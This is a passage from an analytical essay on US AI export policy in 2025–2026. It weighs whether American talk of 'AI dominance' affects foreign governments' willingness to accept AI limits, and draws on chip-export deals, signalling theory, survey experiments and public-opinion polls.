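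Government backing attracts the companies. The secretary of state chairs a group that coordinates loans, loan guarantees, equity investments and political risk insurance. The companies also get faster decisions on export licences and help from American diplomats in finding customers. In New Delhi, the administration added money and people for poorer buyers. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists a new World Bank fund and a Tech Prosperity Corps, a branch of the Peace Corps that will send technical volunteers to help public services use AI.

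Trump's order places duties on sellers but few on buyers. Buyers' obligations come mostly from the security conditions that the Commerce Department attaches to its chip approvals. The order also puts some pressure on buyers' laws by directing the State Department to help partner countries create "pro-innovation" rules and to study foreign regulations that might hold back American products. It does not require buyers' governments to copy American export controls. The Action Plan does call for allies to adopt matching controls, and MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, compared the plan's proposed alliance to NATO. But countries in the exports programme have no duties to one another like those of NATO members.

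### How far the programme had got by late 2026

The Commerce Department launched the programme on 21 October 2025, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*, and took applications from April to the end of June 2026. It received 78, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). The Indian news agency IANS reported in *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) that David Fogel, a Commerce official, called this three times what the department had expected. Former Commerce officials had expected far more than 78, according to a Politico report that GPPi cites. Officials also said they had too few staff for this commercial diplomacy.

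On 16 November 2026, Commerce chose the first 33 consortia. By then it had begun to call AI "Super Intelligence", or SI, and had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program. Stan (2026) explained in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that American diplomats will offer foreign buyers the 33 packages from a "menu". From 30 November, companies could also apply for help with a single deal without offering the full stack. This concession is practical because a government that already has data centres may want only models or applications.

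Inclusion in a package does not guarantee a sale, and Washington reached its big chip deals in the Gulf without using packages. In November 2025, a year before it had any packages to offer, Commerce let G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips. In a statement that Air Freight News reprinted as *Statement on UAE and Saudi chip exports* (2025), officials wrote that the approvals would "promote continued American AI dominance".

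A much larger agreement followed on 23 November 2026. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), Washington will authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, the national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for American-operated data centres in Qatar. The conditions cover physical security, remote access and checks on customers' identities, and American officials will monitor compliance. The department presented the deal as a follow-up to Trump's May 2025 economic agreement with Qatar and did not mention the exports programme.

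Commerce also said that the Qatar deal "secures America's status as the world's leading SI power". Qatar's government still accepted the chips. The Gulf deals are good evidence that open claims of dominance don't drive away a buyer who badly wants the product, though they don't show that such claims attract one. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) urged the administration to treat the programme as statecraft and not as a way to approve "deals industry would pursue anyway". If the Gulf states would have bought Nvidia's chips from any administration, these sales are weak evidence of the programme's influence and even weaker evidence of the speeches' influence.

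### Hierarchy as a bargain

The best academic support for the view comes from the American political scientist David Lake. In *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009), Lake argues that some states have real authority over others, contrary to the usual picture of world politics as a contest among formally equal states. In his account, this authority rests on an exchange. The dominant state provides order, such as protection from attack and dependable rules for trade, and weaker states give up some control over their own policy and come to regard the dominant state's demands as largely legitimate.

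Lake tested this on relations with the United States. He measured a country's security subordination by the number of American troops it hosted and its lack of alliances independent of Washington. He measured its economic subordination by its exchange-rate policy and its dependence on American trade. More subordinate countries spent less of their income on defence, were more open to trade, and were more likely to join American-led wars. On this account, accepting a lower rank can benefit a country, and governments that have accepted it do things for the leader that they would not otherwise do.

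If Lake's bargain were applied to AI, the leader would provide chips, models and perhaps protection against cyberattacks, and the followers would match its export controls. The White House had something close to this in mind. But weaker states must also believe that the leader will not abuse its authority, so the leader needs something like Ikenberry's strategic restraint. In New Delhi, Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," but an administration can refuse global rules and still bind itself in other ways, such as through long-term supply guarantees. Without such a commitment, Lake's theory supports American leadership much better than it supports announcing American dominance.

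### The fear of being cut off

Buyers have reason to hesitate, because a government whose hospitals, ministries and banks depend on American AI could lose access to it over an unrelated dispute. GPPi warned that Washington could make access to its restricted technology conditional on buying American throughout the stack, and expected any administration to use such access as both "carrot and stick". The risk was already real, as Washington had imposed and then lifted export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models that summer.

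The administration answers that buyers can use American technology and remain independent. Kratsios argued that no country can build the whole stack alone, and that sovereignty means owning and using the best technology while keeping data at home. He said American companies would supply the infrastructure without seeking to lock customers in: "They build it; it's yours." He also offered open models that local developers could adapt, and a National Champions Initiative to include partners' AI companies in the American packages.

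Some of this is real protection. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once a ministry has downloaded it, and a country's own data centre would not stop working the day an American official changed policy. But the data centre would still need new chips, and chip rules can change quickly. Kratsios's promise not to impose global standards also fits badly with Trump's order, which says American standards and governance models should be "adopted worldwide".

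The rules did change in November 2026, one day before Commerce named its 33 consortia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the government saw a higher risk of diversion there. Three months earlier, GPPi had named Brazil and Indonesia among the likely targets of the export drive. Companies with an American parent are exempt if they meet reporting requirements, so an American cloud provider in Jakarta can import chips without the licence that an Indonesian competitor needs. In Qatar, too, up to two-thirds of the chips will go to American-operated data centres, so the claim "It's yours" is at best half true of such arrangements.

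There is a respectable defence of the rule. Chinese companies had been renting computing power in other countries that they could not import, which left export controls largely ineffective. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the United States still wanted the whole world to adopt its technology for legitimate commercial use. It also noted that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. One part of the government was tightening access while another was preparing what to offer foreign buyers, who have to plan for both.

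### More customers and more controls

If open dominance attracts followers, partners should adopt more American AI than they otherwise would, especially in markets where Chinese companies compete. More of them should also adopt export controls that match Washington's. The second prediction matters more for coordinated limits, and the first coming true does not guarantee it. The Gulf states buy enormous numbers of chips but have no chipmaking machines to withhold from China. The Netherlands and Japan make such machines, and would keep that leverage even if they refused every American AI package.

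Qatar's security conditions limit who may use the chips, but the United States obtained them by controlling the supply, and a more modest administration could have asked for the same terms. The view would have better support if a government with something to withhold from China voluntarily tightened its own rules and cited American leadership as a reason. The Commerce Department does not seem to be relying on voluntary action. In the November rule, it warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status under American export controls.

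## The view that interests and access matter more than words

Foreign trade ministries can calculate the effects of threats like the one in the November rule. Some analysts think such calculations determine almost entirely how foreign governments respond to Washington. In their view, foreign officials judge Washington by its chips, markets, security guarantees and threats, and discount its speeches, whether the speaker promises partnership or dominance.

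### Access before regulation

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has made this case about AI at greatest length. His paper *The Early Death of International AI Governance* argued that national interests, domestic politics and bad timing make meaningful agreements nearly impossible before a crisis. Washington needs little from other governments on AI rules because it can regulate most of the leading developers itself. Neither Washington nor Beijing wants to open its models to inspectors. Middle powers have little leverage, and if they followed a Chinese initiative they would risk losing "unfettered access to US compute and models". Leicht noticed that many proposals for global governance had changed their rhetoric to suit the Trump administration while their content stayed much the same, and he doubted that better framing would save them.

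Leicht does not expect a friendlier president to make much difference. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he predicted that even a Democratic administration would have little enthusiasm for Europeans regulating American AI companies. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argued that in a divided world, investment attracts governments more strongly than comprehensive policy does, and that "middle powers pursue access over regulation". In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) thought middle powers could compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

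Export controls test the argument better than global treaties do, because Washington has obtained some from its allies. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, notes that the United States persuaded Japan in 2023 to restrict key chipmaking equipment, although some in Tokyo feared Chinese retaliation and lost customers. Park thinks Washington must offset such costs if it wants the cooperation to last. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) also criticises Washington's conduct, calling recent policy "inconsistent and mercurial" and saying that the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan need a steady American position to plan around.

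The phrase "small yard, high fence" is a good example of policy outweighing language. Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, argued in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that the American restrictions grew to cover whole supply chains, and that Beijing built up its own export controls in response. In April 2025 Beijing began requiring licences for seven rare earth elements and magnets. Triolo blames the American chip controls. The tariffs Trump had announced two days earlier were probably at least as important, but they were also policy. Chinese officials' language deserves the same scepticism. NUS Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* argues that Beijing's economic interests override its professed commitment to AI safety, just as Washington's do.

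A more recent case separates the effect of access from that of rhetoric more clearly, because the rhetoric had hardly changed for over a year. On 12 June 2026 Washington barred foreigners, including those working in the United States, from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The South Korean editorial *US AI export controls are real* (2026) cited the ban as a reason for Korea to build its own AI ecosystem at once. Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department adviser, expected more calls for AI sovereignty and some shift towards Chinese open-weight models, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026). His former colleague Emily Weinstein pointed to price, since China can supply models, and often the infrastructure they run on, for much less or for free.

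Even so, the European Union and several European governments joined Pax Silica that same month. In Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere said such governments would work with American technology where they could and "build around what we can't". Buyers behave this way when a supplier is unreliable, whatever they think about rank.

But sceptics can overstate how carefully governments calculate. Leicht himself complained that diplomats had barely reacted to the diffusion rule, which set their countries' access to chips.

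### Why officials discount costless words

Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it does not in itself leave the speaker worse off. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modeled how much a listener can learn from such a statement. In the model, a sender knows something the receiver does not and sends a message about it, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. The more alike their interests are, the more the message can reveal.

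Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain this with a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability. If she would be happiest in the job that suits her, the employer can believe her. If she wants the demanding, better-paid job whatever her ability, she will claim to be able either way, and the employer learns nothing. If she wants to seem only slightly abler than she is, the employer can believe her when she uses broad categories such as "fair" or "excellent", because claiming the next category up might land her in a job she cannot do. The more she wants to exaggerate, the fewer and broader the categories have to be.

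American officials often have reason to promise reliable access to chips whether or not they mean it. A government that planned to use the supply against its partners would call itself a good partner, just as one that meant to keep supplying them through every quarrel would. Sullivan and Vance, who agreed on little else, both promised that America would be the "partner of choice". A foreign minister could learn almost nothing from the phrase. But an ally that also wants to stop chip smuggling has good reason to believe an American warning about a smuggling route.

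Talk of dominance is harder to dismiss as flattery. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, showed that even cheap talk between adversaries can change what they believe about each other's intentions. States that feel menaced may arm, find new allies or strike first, so a government runs a risk by sounding hostile. By this logic, a boast of permanent superiority should be more believable than a promise of friendship. But the boast also pleases American voters, and listeners abroad cannot easily tell how much of it was meant for them.

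Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, measured the effect of such statements during the Berlin Crisis of 1958–63, when Moscow tried to force Western troops out of West Berlin. Using more than 18,000 declassified documents, they compared Soviet and East German actions, public statements and private messages with what the White House wrote about Soviet resolve. Actions influenced the White House most, followed by private messages and then public statements. Katagiri and Min suggest that it is hard to pick out signals of resolve from public statements because there are so many of them and they address several audiences at once. American monitors logged over 10,700 Soviet items on Berlin alone.

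This is good evidence for the sceptics, but it has limits. The White House was judging whether an enemy would carry out its threats, but an ally considering a limit on AI has to judge whether a friend will keep its promises. The documents are also about Soviet resolve, so they cannot show whether anyone felt insulted.

### When the speaker pays

Statements are more informative when the speaker would suffer for not meaning them. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described two kinds of costly signal. Leaders can tie their hands by making a public commitment that voters will punish them for breaking, or they can sink costs by spending up front, as when they mobilise troops. In his model leaders never bluff with either, and on average they do better by tying their hands. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the distinction to AI, counting policy statements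 and votes in international bodies as ways of tying hands, and licensing requirements for AI as sunk costs.

Promising "dominance" does little to constrain a president. Trump can withhold chips from a country and say he is protecting America's lead, or sell them and say he is spreading American technology. Voters would find it hard to catch him breaking the promise. A partner can therefore learn little from the word about its chip supply, but rather more about whether Washington would sign a mutual limit. Promising a "small yard" was riskier because critics could count the restricted technologies.

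Washington could send allies a stronger signal by giving up revenue of its own. Instead, after asking Dutch and Japanese companies to forgo sales in China, it let Nvidia sell the H200 there. Dutch officials could draw conclusions about US policy from that decision without reading the Action Plan.

Speeches can also be useful forecasts. A Chinese buyer who took Sullivan's September 2022 speech seriously had a little time to stock up before the chip controls arrived. A sceptic can accept this, since the buyer would have been listening for news about supply.

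### A worked illustration

Suppose Washington proposes a ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train a single AI model, with inspections, and offers chips to those who join. A government accepts if

*security benefit + access gained > economic cost + status cost*

The status penalty is whatever the government loses by seeming to accept a lower rank, and dominance language is supposed to increase this penalty. All the numbers below are invented for illustration.

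| | Security benefit | Access gained | Economic cost | Status cost: shared-leadership wording | Status cost: dominance wording | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent ally | 4 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 3 | Accepts under both |
| Hedging middle power | 3 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 3 | Accepts under shared leadership, refuses under dominance |
| Rival | 5 | 1 | 12 | 2 | 6 | Refuses under both |

The ally relies on American protection and chips, so it gains 12 and loses 6 or 8, depending on the wording. The middle power buys from both sides and hopes to build its own industry, which a ceiling might hinder. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* describes the same hope in the European Union, India, Japan and others. The middle power gains 8 and loses 7 or 9, so whether it comes out ahead depends on the wording. The rival would have to halt its largest projects for very little in return. It gains 6 and loses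 14 or 18, so even the politest invitation would leave it worse off.

Without status, the other three terms add up to +7 for the ally, +2 for the middle power and −6 for the rival. Wording changes a decision only when this total lies between the two possible status costs, which are 1 and 3 for the middle power, so the other terms must nearly cancel. If governments' totals are spread widely, few will fall in so narrow a gap.

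However, negotiation may put more allies in the position where wording decides their answer. A hard bargainer in Washington would notice that the ally could accept less, and would offer it fewer chips. If its access falls from 8 to 3, the ally gains 7 and loses 6 or 8 depending on the wording, so the wording now decides its answer too. Time can have the same effect. China Focus' *The Alliance Tax* argues that partners in American technology sanctions face rising costs for less certain benefits as China adapts and retaliates.

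Suppose Washington offered to lift its chip controls, raising the rival's access from 1 to 10. The rival would gain 15, but it would lose 14 if the wording were polite and 18 if Washington spoke of dominance. Rhetoric that made no difference when Washington was offering nothing could therefore lead the rival to reject the first serious offer.

People who hold the three views disagree about the size of these terms. Chilukuri and others who worry about dominance language think the loss of status is large and grows steeply as the wording gets stronger. Trump's officials think access is the largest term, and that sounding like the winner makes it look larger. Sceptics think security, access and economic cost are all much larger than status, so they favour remedies such as Park's proposal to offset allies' losses. The diffusion rule addressed access by offering chips to governments that adopted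 American standards and protections (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

### Whether access can be separated from respect

Critics of the sceptical view can object that the inequality wrongly treats access and status as separate terms. A government has to guess how long its access will last, and a low ranking is evidence that it will be among the first to lose out in a shortage. Suppose full and permanent access would be worth 10 to the middle power, and its officials put the chance of keeping it at 50 per cent, which gives the 5 in the table. If a speech about American supremacy lowers their estimate to 30 per cent, access is worth only 3. The middle power now gains 6 and loses 7 even at the lower status cost, so it refuses without pride being involved.

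Officials do seem to treat respect and access as linked. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should be "included in the process" of controlling advanced AI, "rather than having something that gets imposed". This is a request for respect, but a country that is included is also less likely to be surprised by a ban. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* expects Washington to offer partners different capabilities, terms and assurances of continued service. A country's rank would then simply be its priority for access. GPPi noted that some analysts had warned the administration that its "buy American" framing could hurt the exports programme.

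A sceptic can reply that access explains the reactions in all these cases, and that tone predicts access poorly. Anyone who forecast access from officials' vocabulary would have been wrong about both the diffusion rule, written by officials who talked of partners, and the Gulf chip sales, approved by officials who talked of dominance. The sceptic would also expect long supply contracts with penalties to calm a worried ally even if the speeches did not change. If the ally still held back, rank would explain its reaction better than access.

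The reply is convincing about chip exports, where foreign officials can study years of American decisions to grant or refuse licences. It is weaker about a shared limit on AI development. The United States has never administered one, so a government deciding whether to join would have no such record to study and would have to rely more on what American officials said they wanted.

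## What experiments and surveys show about the effect of wording

Survey experiments can separate the effect of a government's words from the effect of its policies. Researchers write several versions of a message, give each respondent one at random, and compare the answers. If two versions describe the same policy in different words, any difference beyond chance must come from the words.

No published experiment seems to have tested how foreigners respond to the same limit in American AI policy when it is described in terms of dominance rather than shared leadership. The closest studies are about territorial disputes, defence spending and cultural exchange.

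### An American message to Japan

In April and May 2017, the political scientists Horiuchi and Agadjanian showed more than 3,000 people in Japan a statement of about 40 words on American policy (*Since Trump's election, the U.S. image abroad has plummeted*, 2018). The speaker was either Trump or "a U.S. congressman", the message was either cooperative or uncooperative, and the subject was either security or educational and cultural exchange. Each person read one of the eight versions and then said how favourably they saw the United States.

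*Has Trump Damaged the U.S. Image Abroad?* (Agadjanian and Horiuchi, 2020) reports that the content of a message affected respondents' opinion of the United States about four times as much as Trump's name did. Trump's name lowered opinion considerably further when the message was uncooperative, but had no significant effect when it was cooperative. The message's subject hardly mattered. An uncooperative message from an unnamed congressman lowered opinion by 0.22 points on a scale that combined four questions.

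The experiment did not separate policy from tone, so it cannot confirm the sceptics' view that foreigners respond to policy and discount the rest. In one uncooperative version, Trump said that Japan should pay entirely for its own protection and "denounced" past American spending on it. The cooperative versions offered closer ties and also applauded Japan's past efforts. A respondent who disliked the first message could have been reacting to the demand for payment or to the criticism. The experiment is good evidence that the message matters more than the messenger, but it does not show whether wording matters.

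The study also measured general goodwill, and people can dislike a country and still want their government to sign an agreement with it. The respondents came from an online work platform and were younger, richer and better educated than Japanese adults as a whole.

The most useful result for AI may be that the speaker's effect depended on the content of the message. If dominance language works as Trump's name did, it should do little harm alongside a generous offer of chips and more alongside a demand that an ally give up sales to China. This is a guess by analogy, but it would explain why Gulf buyers seemed untroubled by language that worried Europeans.

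### The same settlement after different words

An older experiment on Americans, reported in *A Preference for War* (Gottfried and Trager, 2016), comes closer to isolating the effect of wording. In the summer of 2012, 2,500 adults read about a dispute between the United States and Russia over a resource-rich part of the Arctic. In half the versions, the Russian leader said the area was "ours by right" and threatened to enforce Russia's rights on the battlefield. In the other half, he called for negotiations involving the international community.

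Respondents then learned how the dispute ended. The two countries either divided the territory peacefully, with the American share ranging from none to all of it, or fought a war that killed about 1,500 troops on each side. Finally, respondents said whether they approved of how the president had handled the dispute. Because each ending appeared with both Russian statements, Gottfried and Trager could compare reactions to the same terms.

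When the United States got less than half the territory, 38.2 per cent approved of the president after the moderate statement and 31.5 per cent after the aggressive one. A gap of that size would occur by chance about 3 per cent of the time if the wording had no effect. In the researchers' model, aggressive wording lowered approval by almost ten points for the smallest American shares, and by less as the share grew. Aggressive wording also raised approval of a successful war from 28 to 46 per cent.

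So words alone can increase the disapproval a leader faces at home for an unfavourable agreement, as critics of dominance language expect. The terms had a much larger effect, however. Approval was 29 per cent when the United States got nothing and 80 per cent when it got exactly half. Moving from a 40 per cent share to an equal split added 29 points, over four times the average effect of the Russian leader's tone. Approval was also lower when the president took more than half. Public support for a limit on AI might therefore depend more on whether its terms visibly treat both sides alike than on the speeches around it.

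A seven-point difference can still change a decision when the alternatives are close. After the moderate statement, voters approved more of every peaceful division of the territory than of war, whatever the odds of winning. After the aggressive statement, they would have approved more of a president who went to war than of one who accepted 20 per cent of the territory, if the chance of victory was at least 40 per cent. The worked illustration shows the same kind of narrow gap, using invented scores instead of voters' approval.

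The experiment probably overstates the effect the Action Plan's wording could have, since a threat of battle is much harsher than a boast about technology. But it may understate the effect on people in smaller countries such as the Netherlands. The respondents were citizens of a superpower judging a rival of roughly equal standing, and Gottfried and Trager noted that people in weaker countries might react differently to a stronger one.

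### Deaths, patrols and tough talk

Experiments have found larger effects from provocation, where pressure makes people more determined to resist. In *Coercion and Provocation*, Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019) surveyed 1,761 Americans in February 2016 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The respondents read about a dispute with China over American military flights in the East China Sea. When the scenario included no incident, 40 per cent were willing to use force to back up American claims, compared with 64 per cent when China had shot down an American plane and killed its pilot. Respondents were also more willing to accept economic losses, military deaths and some risk of war when the scenario included the attack.

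To test whether these respondents had simply learned that China was more dangerous than they thought, the researchers wrote two further versions in which a Chinese plane made several reckless passes close to an American one. In one, the planes narrowly missed each other, and in the other they collided by chance and the American pilot died. Chinese conduct was almost the same in both, yet support for force was 46 per cent after the near miss and 58 per cent after the collision. A pilot's death in a storm had no such effect. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang concluded that concern for honour and reputation probably explained part of the reaction, though they called the evidence suggestive.

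These results are weak evidence about speeches, because the treatments were deaths and dangerous flying. An abrupt ban on AI models is a closer parallel than a speech, though it causes no deaths. Another comparison in the experiment bears more directly on rank. Some respondents read that experts considered American forces in the area superior to China's, and others read that experts considered them inferior. The attack had about six to ten times as much effect as this difference did. Learning that one's country is weaker does not seem to have much effect by itself, although hearing it from a rival's president is more galling than hearing it from one's own experts.

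Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe ran two national experiments with Chinese internet users between October 2015 and March 2016. In *Here's what China's people really think about the South China Sea*, Weiss (2016) reported that respondents approved when their government talked tough in territorial disputes, even if it then did nothing. In *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, however, Weiss and Dafoe found that respondents disapproved more of inaction after an explicit threat to use force, but approved of bluster, meaning threats too vague to test.

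These experiments tested statements by the Chinese government, so they do not measure how Chinese people react to American boasts. They do suggest that a Chinese leader could answer talk of American dominance in equally grand language and still accept a limit with little political risk, provided the reply had not committed China to anything specific.

Weiss described a parallel study of the effect of American behaviour. Respondents disapproved more of the Chinese government when reminded that American B-52 bombers had crossed China's declared air zone and that American reconnaissance flights had defied Chinese warnings. The survey was running when the US Navy sent patrols through the South China Sea in October 2015 and January 2016, and approval of the government dipped after each one. After an international tribunal ruled against China in July 2016, Weiss advised Washington to keep publicity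 to a minimum because publicizing a Chinese loss of face would increase the pressure on Beijing to respond. The evidence behind that advice mostly concerned American military operations rather than statements.

The effect of American wording also depends heavily on what Chinese leaders choose to publicise. Dafoe, Liu and colleagues (2022) found in *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes* that leaders who draw attention to foreign provocations face more disapproval if they then fail to act tough. If this holds for AI, an American sentence about unchallenged dominance would do the most damage after Chinese officials had repeated it at home, because repeating it would expose them to more disapproval if they later showed restraint.

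In a 2015 experiment, Quek and Johnston asked Chinese respondents about a crisis with Japan in which their government backed down. According to the summary of their paper, *Can China Back Down?*, leaders might calm the public by, for example, appealing to China's peaceful identity or accepting United Nations mediation. This suggests that a Chinese government that wanted to sign an agreement limiting AI could find language to defend it.

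### Recent surveys about AI

Researchers have begun surveying the public in several countries about limits on AI, but they have not varied how Washington describes those limits. The largest relevant experiment dates from December 2025, when Trump's officials had been speaking of dominance for almost a year. For that experiment, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Respondents saw imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war, presented in pairs, and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international.

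People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that favoured safety over one that favoured innovation. The advantage of international over national rules was about a quarter as large and varied by country. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules, Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. The preference for international rules was strongest for military AI.

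After a year of dominance language, the public in those five countries evidently still supported common rules. The language may have reduced that support, but Lundgren and Tallberg have no comparable figures from 2024 to check. Their proposals also had no sponsor, so respondents didn't have to decide whether to accept a limit from a government that claimed to stand above their own. If anything, the results suggest that public opinion in the two strongest AI powers creates less pressure for international limits than public opinion elsewhere.

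*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) measures public support for six military uses of AI among 9,000 respondents in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. People who saw AI as beneficial were substantially more supportive. People who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive, which the researchers had not expected. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who thought AI risky leaned more strongly towards safety rules. The two findings are compatible, because someone who fears AI may want strict rules for it and also want their country's army to have it. Fear of AI therefore does not reliably predict whether people would accept military restraint, whatever language Washington used.

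A direct test would not be difficult to design. Researchers could describe a ceiling on computing power, with the same inspections and offer of chips each time, and change only Washington's introductory sentence. Half the versions would present the ceiling as a way to secure American dominance, and the other half as a responsibility the United States shares with its partners. If researchers also varied the number of chips offered, they could estimate how many more it takes to make up for the less popular wording. The Netherlands and Japan would be sensible places to start, because their governments control exports of chipmaking machines that Washington wants kept out of China.

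### From the public to officials

Even that experiment would test voters, whereas officials negotiate the limits. No known experiment has tested how foreign officials react to dominance wording about AI, so any conclusion about them depends on how closely their reactions resemble other people's.

The political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected experiments that researchers had run in parallel on political elites and ordinary citizens, and tested whether each treatment affected the two groups differently. Guntermann and Lenz (2022) report in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* that only 19 of his 162 comparisons (11.7 per cent) showed a statistically significant difference after he corrected for multiple comparisons. Elites and citizens also held similar views on foreign policy once he accounted for demographics. Kertzer concludes in his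 abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020), that political scientists "overstate the magnitude of elite-public gaps" and that many gaps in attitudes come from who the elites are rather than from their expertise.

This makes the public a reasonable first guide to officials. The two may still react differently, because a study with too few people can miss a real difference. Among Gottfried and Trager's respondents, a change in wording lowered approval from 38.2 to 31.5 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the same fall among officials at the usual standard of significance, a researcher would need about 800 officials in each group. There may not be 1,600 people working on AI agreements in all the allied capitals combined, and few of them would have time for a survey.

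Officials also have more information than respondents in an experiment. A respondent in Japan had 40 words to go on, while a Dutch trade official has the draft agreement, years of American licensing decisions and a colleague who can call Washington to ask what a speech meant. This should weaken the effect of a phrase. But officials are also more likely to see the wording, because they read foreign governments' statements as part of their job, and most voters will never see the Action Plan. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant difference between better-off professionals and other respondents in their preference for international rules, but their "elite" group consisted of people with degrees, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs, very few of whom would ever negotiate a treaty.

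In one historical case, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy was willing to remove American missiles from Turkey if the Soviet Union removed its own from Cuba, but he refused to appear to be conceding to a Soviet demand. His officials offered the trade in secret and warned that publicity would end it. According to Gottfried and Trager, if Moscow had refused, the administration was prepared to make the same exchange publicly, as long as the UN secretary-general proposed it. Kennedy may have been thinking more of voters and allies than of his own pride, but a foreign minister considering an American limit on AI also has voters and allies to consider.

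### Trust in American regulation of AI

Opinion polls cover more countries than the experiments but provide less evidence about causes. In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. It interviewed 28,333 adults outside the United States. *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) shows the European Union well ahead. In the median country 53 per cent trusted it and 34 per cent did not. The figures were 37 and 48 per cent for the United States, and 27 and 60 per cent for China.

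Trust varied widely by country around these medians. At least six in ten people in Nigeria, Israel, India and Kenya trusted the United States, as did half or more in South Korea, Hungary, Indonesia and South Africa. Most of the European countries were distrustful. Americans were almost evenly divided, with 44 per cent trusting their own country and 47 per cent not. Only 7 per cent of Japanese adults trusted China.

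These answers seem to have reflected general feelings about each power more than views on AI policy. In Turkey, 57 per cent of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, against 12 per cent of those with an unfavourable view. Pew found the same pattern in every country it surveyed outside the United States. Trust also varied with political leaning. In Australia, 53 per cent of people on the right trusted the United States on AI, compared with 15 per cent of people on the left.

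People who distrust American regulation may still be willing to accept a limit. Pew asked whether the United States would regulate AI *effectively*. Someone who answered no might have thought Washington too domineering, or too lax with its own companies. Someone who thought it too lax could welcome an American proposal for strict common limits.

Pew carried out its survey before the Action Plan appeared in July 2025, so the figures cannot be a reaction to it. They also measure opinion at only one point in time, so they cannot show whether it was changing. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 still relied on them, according to dev.ua's *The world does not trust the US and China in regulating AI*.

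Even if a later poll showed a fall in Washington's ratings on AI regulation, AI rhetoric would be only one of several possible causes. In an Asahi Shimbun poll conducted between late February and early April 2025, 77 per cent of Japanese respondents doubted that the United States would protect Japan in an emergency, and 66 per cent wanted an independent stance in negotiations with Washington. Asia Times attributed the mood to Trump's tariffs, disruptive foreign policy and insulting inaccuracies, and did not list AI as a cause. A Japanese respondent angry about car tariffs could easily rate Washington lower on AI regulation as well.

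Put as a sum,

*change in trust = effect of AI rhetoric + effect of tariffs + effect of other disputes + combined effects*

A poll measures only the overall change in trust. Agadjanian and Horiuchi's results suggest that the interaction between language and policy may be large, since Trump's name did harm only when the policy was also uncooperative. If dominance language behaves similarly, there may be no good way to divide a fall in trust between the language and the tariffs, because either might have done less harm without the other.

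Pollsters who happened to be running a survey during a major AI speech, in a week without tariff news, could compare answers from the days before and after it, much as Weiss and Dafoe did with the naval patrols. They could also ask about trust in American policy on an unrelated subject, such as disease control. If trust on AI fell after the speech but trust on disease control did not, the speech would be a much better explanation than general anger at Washington.

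## How the Biden administration's language was received, 2022 to early 2025

The Biden administration used the gentler vocabulary for a fairly long time. Starting in October 2022, its officials sought all four kinds of limits, through measures ranging from export controls to United Nations texts. Foreign ministers and diplomats responded publicly, so the record of these years includes the reactions of people who negotiate, which the experiments could not provide.

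### Beijing's answer to the small yard

Chinese officials never accepted that the American controls were narrow. On 8 October 2022, a day after the Commerce Department issued its chip controls and four days before Sullivan took up the phrase "small yard, high fence", the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, accused Washington of abusing export controls to preserve its "sci-tech hegemony". Beijing was already accusing the United States of seeking dominance when Sullivan promised to "defend, not dominate".

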